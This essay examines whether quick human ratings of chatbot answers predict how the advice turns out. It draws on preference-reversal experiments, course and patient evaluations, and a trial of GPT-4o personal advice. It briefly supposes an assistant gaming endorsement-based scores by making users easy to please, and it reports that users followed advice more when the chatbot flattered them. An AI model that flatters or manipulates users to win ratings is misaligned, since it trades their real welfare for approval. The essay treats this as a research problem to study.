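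People also get used to their circumstances over time. Kahneman and colleagues note that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy. A woman who stays in a boring job may rate her life as fine after a year, partly because she no longer expects anything better.

Averaging over many people reduces the effect of luck but not of adaptation. With 1,000 people in each group, about 800 will praise B and 600 will praise A, a gap of 20 percentage points that chance will rarely shift by more than four points. One person's good luck offsets another's bad luck, but a recession that hits everyone who resigned in the same spring won't average out.

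Adaptation tends to move everyone's answers in the same direction. If people in dull jobs rate their satisfaction at 5 out of 10 at first and 6.5 a year later because they have lowered their expectations, a larger sample will only measure the 6.5 more precisely. Comparing them with people who resigned corrects for this only if both groups have adapted equally, and there is no reason to expect that.

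Whether adaptation makes the answer wrong depends on the theory of welfare. If the woman now feels better from hour to hour, a hedonist will say that her life has improved. If she is as bored as before but no longer minds the boredom when she sums up her life, her satisfaction score has risen even though her days feel no better. Collecting sampled feelings as well as life satisfaction helps to tell these two cases apart. An objective-list theorist might add that she has lost the chance to use her abilities, whatever she says about it.

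### When the advice changes what she wants

Suppose the woman once wanted to run a department. Her assistant tells her repeatedly that ambition is making her unhappy, and she resigns, moves to the coast and takes part-time work. A year later she is content and thinks her old ambitions were foolish. Her earlier self would have been appalled. Both judgements are sincere, and more information about what happened may not settle the disagreement, because it is about what matters.

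The philosopher Derek Parfit's case of addiction makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, that we should side with the later self, who has to live the life. In his case, a free drug gives you no pleasure but leaves you with a strong desire for it every morning and severe suffering if you go without. Starting on the drug plainly wouldn't improve your life, though it would if welfare were simply the number of desires satisfied, since you could satisfy a new one every day. Creating a desire and then satisfying it does not by itself do anyone good.

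Measuring welfare by the earlier self's preferences also fails, as the case of the orphan monk shows. He prefers the monastery because he knows nothing else. If a year as a gardener taught him to love gardens, it would be perverse to count that year as a failure because he had not wanted it beforehand.

How the woman's view changed seems to matter more than which view came later. If she tried part-time work, compared it with her old job and changed her mind, her new view deserves considerable weight. But if she changed her mind because an assistant repeated one opinion every evening for months, the assistant partly produced her endorsement. If welfare is measured by later endorsement, an assistant could score very well by making its users easy to please.

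Because advice might change a person's values, researchers can record beforehand what she hopes for and what she would count as a bad result. Later they can score the outcome by both her old values and her new ones, and report the scores separately. If the two scores agree, the study has a firm answer. Otherwise, measures of sleep, debt or friendship may show whether she has lost something she cared about both before and after the advice. In some cases the evidence will still not support a single verdict, and averaging the two scores would hide that.

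### How long to wait

In the conference paper *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies collect later outcomes by asking consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate their systems, and would train on them only once researchers had validated them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues also want every provider to offer at least one mode that it designs and tests for users' long-term well-being.

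Anderson and colleagues suggest taking the questions from established instruments, such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and also asking about outcomes specific to the decision. The specific outcomes are probably more useful for someone who asked about her job. Her overall satisfaction depends on her health, her partner and much else, but whether she has found work and can pay the rent is directly relevant to the advice. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to a single theory of welfare, so a company could still choose whichever outcomes make its product look best.

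They acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and intrusive. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good reason to try follow-ups, but it doesn't make the answers representative. For example, a user who lost her flat after taking the advice may cancel her subscription and never see the questions.

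A follow-up after days or weeks may be late enough to assess advice about a quarrel or a revision timetable. After a resignation, a follow-up that early would mostly measure relief. Kahneman and colleagues observe that people often judge a lasting state by the transition into it, and the woman would still be in the middle of that transition.

Waiting longer also makes the effect of one piece of advice harder to detect, because illness, new relationships and changes in the economy increasingly affect people's lives too. If that effect halves relative to the other variation in their lives, a study needs about four times as many people to detect it. Participants also drop out, and the company may have replaced the model before the results come in. Researchers should therefore choose the length of follow-up based on when they expect the main consequences of the advice, and do so before they see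 any results. For advice about resigning on four months' savings, a year seems the minimum, since it leaves time for the money to run out, for her to find another job and for the novelty of that job to wear off.

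## How do speed and side-by-side display change what people prefer?

The woman spent half a minute on two answers shown together before she clicked, but a year after resigning she will be living with only one course of action. Experiments with consumer goods and small treats show that seeing options together can reverse people's preferences. There is less evidence on the effect of speed, and it is mixed.

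### One dictionary or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, which psychologists call joint evaluation. The rest saw only one and believed the shop had no other, which is called separate evaluation.

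Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the bigger one, despite its torn cover. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller, intact dictionary. The evidence for that second difference was weak by itself (chance would produce one as large about one time in ten), but the reversal between the two conditions was far too large to attribute to chance.

Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so students who see only one dictionary judge it by the condition of its cover. When they see both, they can tell that one has twice as many entries.

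Salaries show the same pattern. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports what students would pay two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the language the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. When students saw the two side by side, they offered the experienced programmer more, $33,200 to $31,200. When they saw only one, they offered the experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

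Telling people the range of a feature's values can remove the reversal. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, 202 students priced two CD players, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure. Students who were told only that a lower figure was better offered more for the clearer player when they saw both ($228 to $204), but more for the one that held more discs when each student saw only one player ($256 to $212). Students who were also told the range of distortion figures on the market offered more for the clearer player either way, $222 to $186 when they saw both and $222 to $177 when they saw one.

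Joint evaluation looks like the better guide to dictionaries, since people buy them for the entries. It also prevents some mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who see both sets realise that they could throw the broken pieces away. It is harder to say which judgement is mistaken in an example repeated in Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), about two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 and has a clean record. People tend to favour the first candidate when they compare the two and the second when they judge each alone.

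Comparing two answers can help the woman with the difficult manager notice what one of them leaves out. Answer B recommends that she find another job before she resigns, which could make her realize that answer A doesn't mention how long her savings will last. If she saw only A, with a thumbs-up button under it, she might never notice the omission.

### Differences that disappear afterwards

Comparison also draws attention to differences that won't matter later. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people usually choose by comparing options and then live with only one of them. While comparing, people overestimate how much the difference between the options will affect their happiness, an error Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias.

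In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each considered a single figure.

| Copies sold | Students who compared all four | Students who saw one |
|---|---|---|
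| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures thought that selling 240 copies of a book instead of 80 would make them about five points happier. Among students who saw only one figure, the gap was 0.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups expected to be miserable if they sold nothing. Hsee and Zhang conclude that people who see one option can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad, so comparison exaggerates differences of degree much more than differences between good and bad. When they replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, the two groups gave almost the same answers, because students already know how good a B is.

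Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments recorded choices, so it is less open to the objection that anyone who gives four ratings in a row will spread them out, and that people who see one number have no common scale to rate it on. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the bigger chocolate. Hsee and Zhang assigned other students to one of the two tasks without mentioning the alternative. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

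Another group chose for other students. Hsee and Zhang told them to pick whatever would make those students happiest, and explained that the students would never hear about the other option. Again, 65% picked the failure. Contractors who rate chatbot answers are in much the same position, because they see two answers and choose for a user who will normally see only one.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. The poetry-book result replicated, although participants in that experiment did not actually sell any poems.

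None of these experiments involved chatbots, but they suggest what to expect when two answers appear together. Suppose A has 350 words, with headings and a friendly opening, and B has 250 plainer words. The woman will easily notice the difference when she sees both. If she had received only B, she probably wouldn't have wished for a heading or another 100 words. If B were insulting, or one unbroken block of text, she would mind even without seeing A. So when some feature of length, tone or formatting keeps winning comparisons, developers could check whether people who get a single answer without that feature miss it.

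The same problem affects the futures that the answers describe. Hsee and Zhang give the example of a choice between a tedious job at $70,000 and an interesting one at $60,000. When the jobs are shown side by side, the extra $10,000 is easy to see. After choosing, the person lives on one salary and rarely thinks about the other, but notices every day whether the work is dull. Seeing the advice side by side could therefore tempt the woman to stay for the money as easily as a warm tone could tempt her to resign.

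### Forecasting one's own feelings

A rater who tries to judge answers by their consequences has to forecast how she will feel. Kahneman and Sugden argued that people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt. Hsee and Zhang, surveying earlier research, add that people overlook the other events that will fill their lives, and may expect too much from income and status and too little from hobbies and friends. A rater who makes these mistakes will probably overrate advice that promises a dramatic change.

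Students given only one task, however, predicted fairly accurately, just before they started, how they would feel overall. Those about to write about a success predicted 2.52 and later reported 2.41. Those about to write about a failure predicted −0.65 and reported −0.71. They knew of only one option, so they had no difference between options to exaggerate. Hsee and Zhang therefore advise people to imagine living with each option by itself before they choose. That seems sensible, but the students were forecasting how they would feel during a few minutes of a familiar activity, which is much easier than forecasting how they would feel during a year without a job.

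### Does it help to think for longer?

The obvious remedy for hasty ratings is to slow raters down. Whether it works depends on what they do with the time.

Hsee and Zhang tell a story about a man choosing between two equally expensive sets of speakers. He liked the look of one set and thought the other was ugly. A salesperson took him to a soundproof room, where he compared them carefully and decided that the ugly set sounded slightly better, so he bought it. At home its appearance annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. This is only a story, but it shows how people can put extra care into finding ever smaller differences.

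Giving reasons can also distort people's choices. Hsee and Zhang, citing Wilson and Schooler (1991), say that people who analyse their reasons while choosing may give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to write in a comment box that an answer was better organised than to explain that it left you calm enough to think. People also like choices they can defend. Hsee and Zhang mention an experiment in which most participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, though most expected to enjoy the small one more.

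However, people are sometimes more worked up when they decide than when they live with the result, which Hsee and Zhang list as another cause of bad choices. If the woman reads the two answers right after a row with her manager, she may well judge them better the next morning. More time also helps when a claim can be checked. She would probably miss a false claim about unemployment benefit in half a minute of reading, but five minutes of checking would expose it.

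Slower ratings are not always better, so a developer who makes raters wait or explain their choices would have to test whether this helps.

### When more raters make it worse

Collecting more ratings cancels out unrelated mistakes but not shared ones, and it can even make a shared mistake worse.

Suppose one of two answers is better for the person who asked, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking it. The majority of 25 raters will then be right about 85% of the time. But if the worse answer is longer and warmer, and this lowers each rater's chance of picking the better one to 40%, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time.

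| Raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A real set of questions will contain both kinds. If each rater has a 60% chance of being right on seven questions in ten and a 40% chance on the other three, one rater will be right 54% of the time. A panel of 25 will be right about 64% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 69%. The figure won't pass 70% however many raters the developer adds, because a large panel will nearly always be wrong on the other three questions in ten. Larger panels will also look more trustworthy, since two panels of 101 would nearly always agree with each other.

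A developer therefore can't use agreement between raters to tell a good panel from one with a shared bias. To find the bias, the developer has to change a possible cause, such as the length of the answers or how they are displayed, and see whether raters then prefer a different answer.

### The same words, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of chatbot answers from a public collection and had a speech program read them aloud. Of the 94 people whose ratings they kept, some read the answers and others listened to them. Each person scored answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number.

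About nine people scored each answer in each medium. Single raters were inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 is perfect consistency. Averaging the nine ratings was fairly reliable, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Yet readers and listeners preferred the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, close to the 50 expected by chance.

That result is less alarming than it looks. In some pairs the two answers scored almost the same, so small errors could decide the winner, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only the clearer cases. The reliability figures also reflect differences between answers to different questions, so a panel could have high reliability and still struggle to separate two answers to the same question. But noise doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The medium shifted preferences by different amounts on different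 questions, and a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the scores significantly better.

Longer answers scored higher whether people read or listened to them, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. The answer presented second also scored slightly higher. Neither length nor order has any obvious connection to what would help the person who asked. Listeners took 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for readers, but their ratings were not significantly more consistent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the medium changed too.

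Lambert points out that preference data also depend on how many points the rating scale has and whether it allows a tie. Anthropic's eight-point scale, for example, had no midpoint, so a rater who thought two replies were equally good still had to favor one.

People can also express different preferences when asked to name a price than when asked to choose. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) report that the surrounding options sway people less when they state what they would pay than when they choose. They theorize that naming a price makes people think of standards outside the set of options, such as what similar goods cost. Nobody pays separately for a chatbot's answer, but a developer could use the same idea by asking people how an answer compares with what a good careers adviser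 would say.

### Would a different question help?

Developers could also ask raters "Which answer will help more in six months?" instead of "Which answer is better?", so that raters at least know what to judge.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a simple game to test whether the wording of a preference question matters. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle earns and loses points, then compared pairs of short paths across a map. Some were asked which path they preferred, some which had "better immediate outcomes", and some which reflected "better decision-making". The last two can differ, since buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

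Both special questions shifted people's choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the effect of asking about immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Only nine people answered each question. In a version of the game that involved luck, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the wording significantly shifted choices towards the better decisions. Teaching participants how to judge the paths had clearer effects than rewording the question, though part of the benefit disappeared when they moved to a different game.

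These players knew the rules and could work out which path was better, but a rater with half a minute can't tell how the woman will be doing in six months. InstructGPT's developers dropped their question about potential harm for much the same reason. Asking raters about the future might just lead them to prefer whichever answer sounds more prudent.

In the chocolate experiment, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students directly which task would make other people happier, and 66% still named the failure with the big chocolate. Asking about happiness did not correct the error when students saw both tasks together. Students who considered one task at a time forecast their feelings accurately.

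It would therefore make sense to change the display as well as the question. The woman could read one answer, imagine following it, and predict how she will be doing in six months before she sees the other. Like the students pricing CD players, she would also need a basis for comparison. If job searches in her line of work usually take three to nine months, she should know that before she judges advice to resign with four months' savings. Seeing both answers afterwards would still help her notice what each leaves out. We won't know whether the resulting ratings are better until researchers compare them with what happened to the people who took the advice.

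## What happened when teaching, medicine and social media checked ratings against later outcomes?

Universities and hospitals were collecting ratings long before chatbots existed, and researchers have compared those ratings with exam results, illness and deaths. In most cases, people rate one option rather than compare two. A student rates her professor and a patient rates his care, usually without seeing the alternative. But they have a semester of classes or a year of appointments to judge by, so they know far more than someone who has just read a chatbot's answer.

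### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Students usually choose their professors, which makes it hard to tell whether popular professors teach well. If the keenest students all pick the same professor, that class will do well however it is taught. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students to core classes at random. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

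All the calculus students take the same exams, and each professor marks one question for everybody, so a generous marker can't raise only his own students' grades. Every student, including those who plan to major in the humanities, must also take later courses that require calculus, such as physics and aeronautics.

Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' scores in calculus and in the later courses. They then compared both effects with the professor's average student evaluations.

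Students whose professors had higher evaluations did better in calculus but worse in later courses. The rank correlation between professors' evaluations and their effect on scores was 0.36 for calculus and −0.31 for later courses. The pattern was the same for all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including one about how much the student had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses, after adjusting for the students' ability, ranked sixth in evaluations.

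Students of more experienced professors scored lower in calculus but higher in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones cover more and give students a deeper understanding. They admit that this is speculation. Students who got a poor calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards, so good teaching may be only part of the reason for their later scores.

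These effects are small. A professor who is one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raises a student's later scores by about 5% of a standard deviation. The correlations are also less reliable than they look. When Carrell and West rank the professors on each effect, the two rankings correlate at −0.68, but the variances and covariance in their model imply a correlation between the effects of only about −0.15, which could easily be due to chance. The correlations with evaluations use the same rankings, so they have the same problem.

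The negative result comes from calculus, where the exams were most uniform. In a 2008 version of the paper, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West conclude only that evaluations predict later achievement poorly. The registrar randomly assigned students to professors, but whatever made some professors popular was not randomised. The safest reading is that choosing professors by their evaluations would not have improved students' later work, and might have harmed it slightly.

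### Feeling that you have learned

An experiment at Harvard suggests one reason why students give higher ratings to teaching that helps them less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 students. In the passive class, students listened to a polished lecture and watched the instructor solve example problems. In the active class, they tried the problems in small groups before seeing the same solutions. Both classes used the same slides and handouts.

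Half the students had an active class on statics and then a lecture on fluids, while the other half had a lecture on statics and then an active class on fluids. After each class, they said how much they felt they had learned. They then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

Students felt they had learned less in the active classes than in lectures, by 0.56 standard deviations, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If both measures followed a bell curve, the average student in an active class would have outscored about 68% of those in a lecture, but rated her own learning lower than about 71% of them rated theirs.

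Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students afterwards. Fifteen said the active classes were disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. The students seem to have taken their confusion as a sign that they weren't learning, even though working through it helped them.

The main weakness is that students took the test straight after class. The results show that their ratings were wrong about what they had just learned, but not whether the gain lasted, and a gain that disappeared within a week would do them little good. The experiment also covered only two class meetings, and the students had little experience of classes taught entirely this way.

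Deslauriers and colleagues describe felt and actual learning as negatively correlated. That is true when comparing the two teaching methods, but need not be true among students in the same class. Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned. So ratings could be a fair guide to which lectures went well, but not to whether to lecture at all. Similarly, ratings might rank one AI assistant's answers quite well, yet mislead a developer comparing it with an assistant that makes users do more of the thinking.

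Explaining this to raters may help. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester on the evidence that a fluent lecture can create a false sense of learning. By the end, over 65% of the students said they felt significantly better about active learning than before. There was no comparison class, so a semester of active teaching might have improved their views even without the explanation.

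### A correlation that shrank

For decades, the best evidence for course evaluations came from large courses in which each section has its own instructor and everyone sits the same exam. If students can judge teaching, the sections that give higher ratings should get higher scores. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled the studies of such courses and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores. Universities have cited his result ever since as proof that students learn more from professors they rate highly.

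Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 of these studies and found that most covered ten sections or fewer. With five sections, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. One study of five sections found an average correlation of 0.85 across its rating questions, while the largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

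Uttl and colleagues therefore estimated what the correlation would be without this distortion. They also looked separately at the 34 studies that adjusted for students' prior ability, since able students may both score well and give generous ratings.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated of two instructors taught more |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's figure from 1981 | 0.43 | 64% |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 57% |
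| All 97, corrected for small studies | 0.12 | 54% |
| The 34 that allowed for ability, corrected for small studies | −0.06 | 48% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes ratings and learning both follow bell curves. A department that promoted the higher-rated of two instructors would pick the one whose students learned more nearly two times in three on Cohen's figure, and about half the time on the lowest figure. The uncertainty around that lowest figure runs from −0.17 to 0.07, so it is consistent with no relationship or a very weak one.

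Defenders of evaluations say that students are uniquely placed to judge an instructor because they watch him for a whole term. Students do see whether he is organised and answers questions, but they may also mark him down for his accent or because the course was compulsory. An average correlation near zero could hide real correlations in both directions, and at the Air Force Academy higher evaluations did go with better scores in the same course. Exams also miss some of what good teaching can do. A professor who made students love statistics might deserve high ratings even if their marks were ordinary.

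### Satisfied patients

In medicine, the most alarming result comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a US survey that follows the same people for two years. In the first year, 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. Fenton and colleagues combined these answers into a satisfaction score and checked death records for 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years.

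In that time, 1,396 patients died. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (uncertainty range 5% to 53%). If 35 per 1,000 of the least satisfied patients had died, a 26% higher risk would mean about 44 per 1,000 of the most satisfied. The most satisfied patients were also more likely to go into hospital the following year, and their care cost about 9% more.

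Fenton and colleagues suspect that some doctors please patients by agreeing to drugs, scans and procedures that do little good and sometimes do harm. They cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. But they did not trace any deaths to unnecessary treatment. They also point out that patients can stay satisfied when a doctor refuses a request, if the doctor takes their concerns seriously. Refusing this way takes longer, so a busy doctor may find it easier to agree.

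Illness does not seem to explain why the most satisfied patients were more likely to die. Sicker patients may be more satisfied because they depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them, but Fenton and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients were on average in better physical and mental health. When they left out patients who had poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44%, whereas it should have fallen if illness were the explanation.

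That is a good reply, but not a conclusive one. After adjustment, the most satisfied patients were more likely to call their health excellent and also more likely to call it poor, so the group may have mixed healthy people with very ill ones. They were also six years older on average than the least satisfied, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for age. A count of chronic diseases can't distinguish mild heart disease from the kind that kills someone within a year.

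Most other research on patients' experience points the opposite way. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* covers 55 studies and finds that better experience generally goes with better health, more use of preventive care and closer adherence to treatment. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and add that hospitals with better patient experience tend to be safer. Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* covers 30 studies from 2000 to 2023 and reports less consistent results on safety.

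Four of the five questions Fenton and colleagues used were about what the doctor did in the consulting room, so the ratings measured more than vague contentment.

The favourable studies also have problems. A patient may rate her care highly because she recovered well. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports higher death rates in counties where people give local health facilities lower ratings online. Worse care could explain this, or people in unhealthy counties might rate similar care more harshly. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality* followed 5,135 patients aged 65 or over and found that their reported experiences of care were linked to survival only in some racial groups. Patients joined the study by answering a survey at least six months after their diagnosis, so it left out anyone who died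 of the cancer sooner.

Some of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. Fenton and colleagues compared patients with one another, but a hospital manager wants to compare doctors. Suppose each doctor's sickest patients are the most grateful. Among each doctor's patients, the more satisfied ones would then be more likely to die, but the doctors with the best average ratings could still be the ones who keep the most patients alive.

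Ratings of a doctor's manner are quite different from ratings of advice. A closer parallel is the patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options before someone chooses a treatment. A good one may be unpleasant to read because it lists risks the patient had not thought about. Researchers can test an aid by giving it to a random half of patients, then comparing what the two groups know about their options and, months later, whether they regret their choice. Regret is harder to interpret than knowledge, because patients may judge a choice by how it turned out (outcome bias), and a patient whose operation went well may never learn that she didn't need it.

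### Feeds without a final exam

Social media companies collect far more feedback than universities or hospitals, but much of it is behaviour, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent, which researchers call engagement. Someone who reads an argument between strangers to the end gives the company evidence that he wants to see more arguments, even if he then closes the app in a bad mood.

One check is to ask users which posts they would like to see and compare their answers with a ranking based on engagement. A mismatch would show that the feed departs from what people say they want, but not which ranking is better for them, because an answer given just after reading a post is still a quick rating. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and be no happier or wiser for getting it.

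A trial can measure something closer to welfare by paying a random group of users to leave a platform for several weeks, then comparing their mood, habits and knowledge with those of users who stayed. This tests the whole platform, including party invitations and news of old friends, so it can't isolate the effect of how the company orders posts. It also tests leaving alone, which is different from leaving along with everyone you know.

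To test the ranking itself, a company would have to randomise the feed. Some users would see posts ranked by clicks and others would see posts ranked by survey answers, and researchers would follow both groups long enough to detect any difference in their lives. A developer could do the same with two versions of an assistant, one trained on quick preferences and the other on users' later reports.

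### When the thing people like is also the thing that helps

The evidence from teaching and medicine suggests that ratings predict later outcomes better when people can observe quality at the time, as when a patient judges whether her doctor listened. Ratings predict less well when the benefit depends on effort, discomfort or delay, because people experience these before they give the rating and benefit only afterwards. The Harvard experiment supports this most strongly, because it randomised the teaching method and kept almost everything else the same. The Air Force results also fit, though less securely. Fenton and colleagues' results fit only if unnecessary treatment explains the deaths.

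Adherence to treatment doesn't fit this pattern well. People who take tablets for high blood pressure don't feel better at the time and may have side effects. Any benefit comes years later, and they will never know whether the tablets prevented a stroke. Yet the reviews find that patients who report better experiences are more likely to follow their treatment and tend to have better health.

The most likely explanation is that being listened to helps cause the benefit. A patient who trusts her doctor is more likely to keep taking her tablets, so her rating can predict her health even if she doesn't know whether the tablets work. Whether ratings predict a later outcome therefore depends on whether the feature people reward also helps cause it. A doctor's attention may improve patients' health, but a lecturer's polish apparently doesn't improve students' learning, at least when it replaces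 practice.

Effort doesn't always put people off. Deslauriers and colleagues suppose that nearly all students would prefer a week of private tutoring to their usual lectures, even though a good tutor makes them work hard. This is a thought experiment, but it fits what the students said in interviews. They complained about interruptions, confusion and the fear that nobody would correct their mistakes, but none complained about working in groups. A tutor can correct mistakes immediately. Demanding teaching may therefore earn good ratings if students can see that their effort is helping them learn.

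The woman thinking of leaving her job may well underrate answer B, because following it means an awkward talk with her manager and then weeks of applications. If B were as warm as A, she might like it more and be more likely to have the talk, in which case her higher rating would be a good sign. But warmth would also make her more likely to follow A, whose advice is to resign with four months' savings.

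## Do people's ratings of AI advice predict how the advice turns out?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would require recording which of two pieces of AI advice people preferred, then checking months later how the people who received each piece were doing. Researchers have instead followed people who received one piece of advice, asked users to rate the same answer twice, and asked raters to guess which advice would help most in the long run. Some evidence also comes from programming, where the results of using an AI tool arrive within hours.

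### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2025. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and about 95% of them answered more questions two to three weeks later.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight gave advice on a problem with the person's health, career or relationships. These eight differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether they included details about the person. The ninth version talked about hobbies, for comparison.

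Among people who received personal advice, 75.6% later said they had followed it. The figure stayed above 60% even for advice that an AI grader judged to be high-stakes. But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. All of these figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

Personal advice did not leave people measurably better off than a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, physical symptoms and other matters into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group right after the conversation. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which is consistent with no difference. A developer who chose between the two kinds of conversation by how people felt right afterward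 would have picked hobbies, with no clear lasting benefit to users.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Those who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

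Right after the conversation, people also rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was for them and for others, and how strongly they intended to follow it. Each extra point on the intention scale was associated with roughly double the odds that the person later reported following the advice. People were also slightly more likely to follow advice that surprised them. There was no detectable link between how valuable they rated the advice and whether they followed it.

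Value ratings can still be useful. The researchers put all six ratings into one statistical model, which estimates what each rating adds once the others are known. If people intend to follow advice because they think it is valuable, their stated intention already contains most of what the value rating could add. But a developer who wants to know what people will do should probably ask them that, as well as whether they think the answer is good.

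The fact that people followed advice doesn't prove it was good, either. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more.

Luettgau and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its supplement, whether people who rated the advice more highly in the first session had better well-being later. They could check this with their data, since about 1,900 people received personal advice and returned for follow-up, which is enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.05.

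The correlation between people's ratings of AI advice and their later well-being would probably be small, even if the ratings were sensible. People's well-being scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or more, so their starting scores account for about 80% of the variation at follow-up, leaving little for one conversation to explain. Asking whether the problem they sought advice about had improved would be a fairer test.

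The trial doesn't directly test pairwise comparisons, because nobody in it compared two answers. But the researchers assigned the eight advice versions at random, so they could check whether the versions people rated highest at first also left them best off. When the chatbot had people's personal details, they followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at follow-up. If the first ratings also favoured the versions with personal details, that would be modest evidence that ratings can rank systems correctly.

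### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that has people rate the same answer twice. The first rating request appears after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or job applications. The user scores the answer on a five-point scale for relevance, accuracy, trustworthiness and other qualities.

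BITE then checks the emails that the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the user the original answer and asks whether they would now rate it differently. Someone who asked where to go on holiday might be asked again when they open a booking confirmation.

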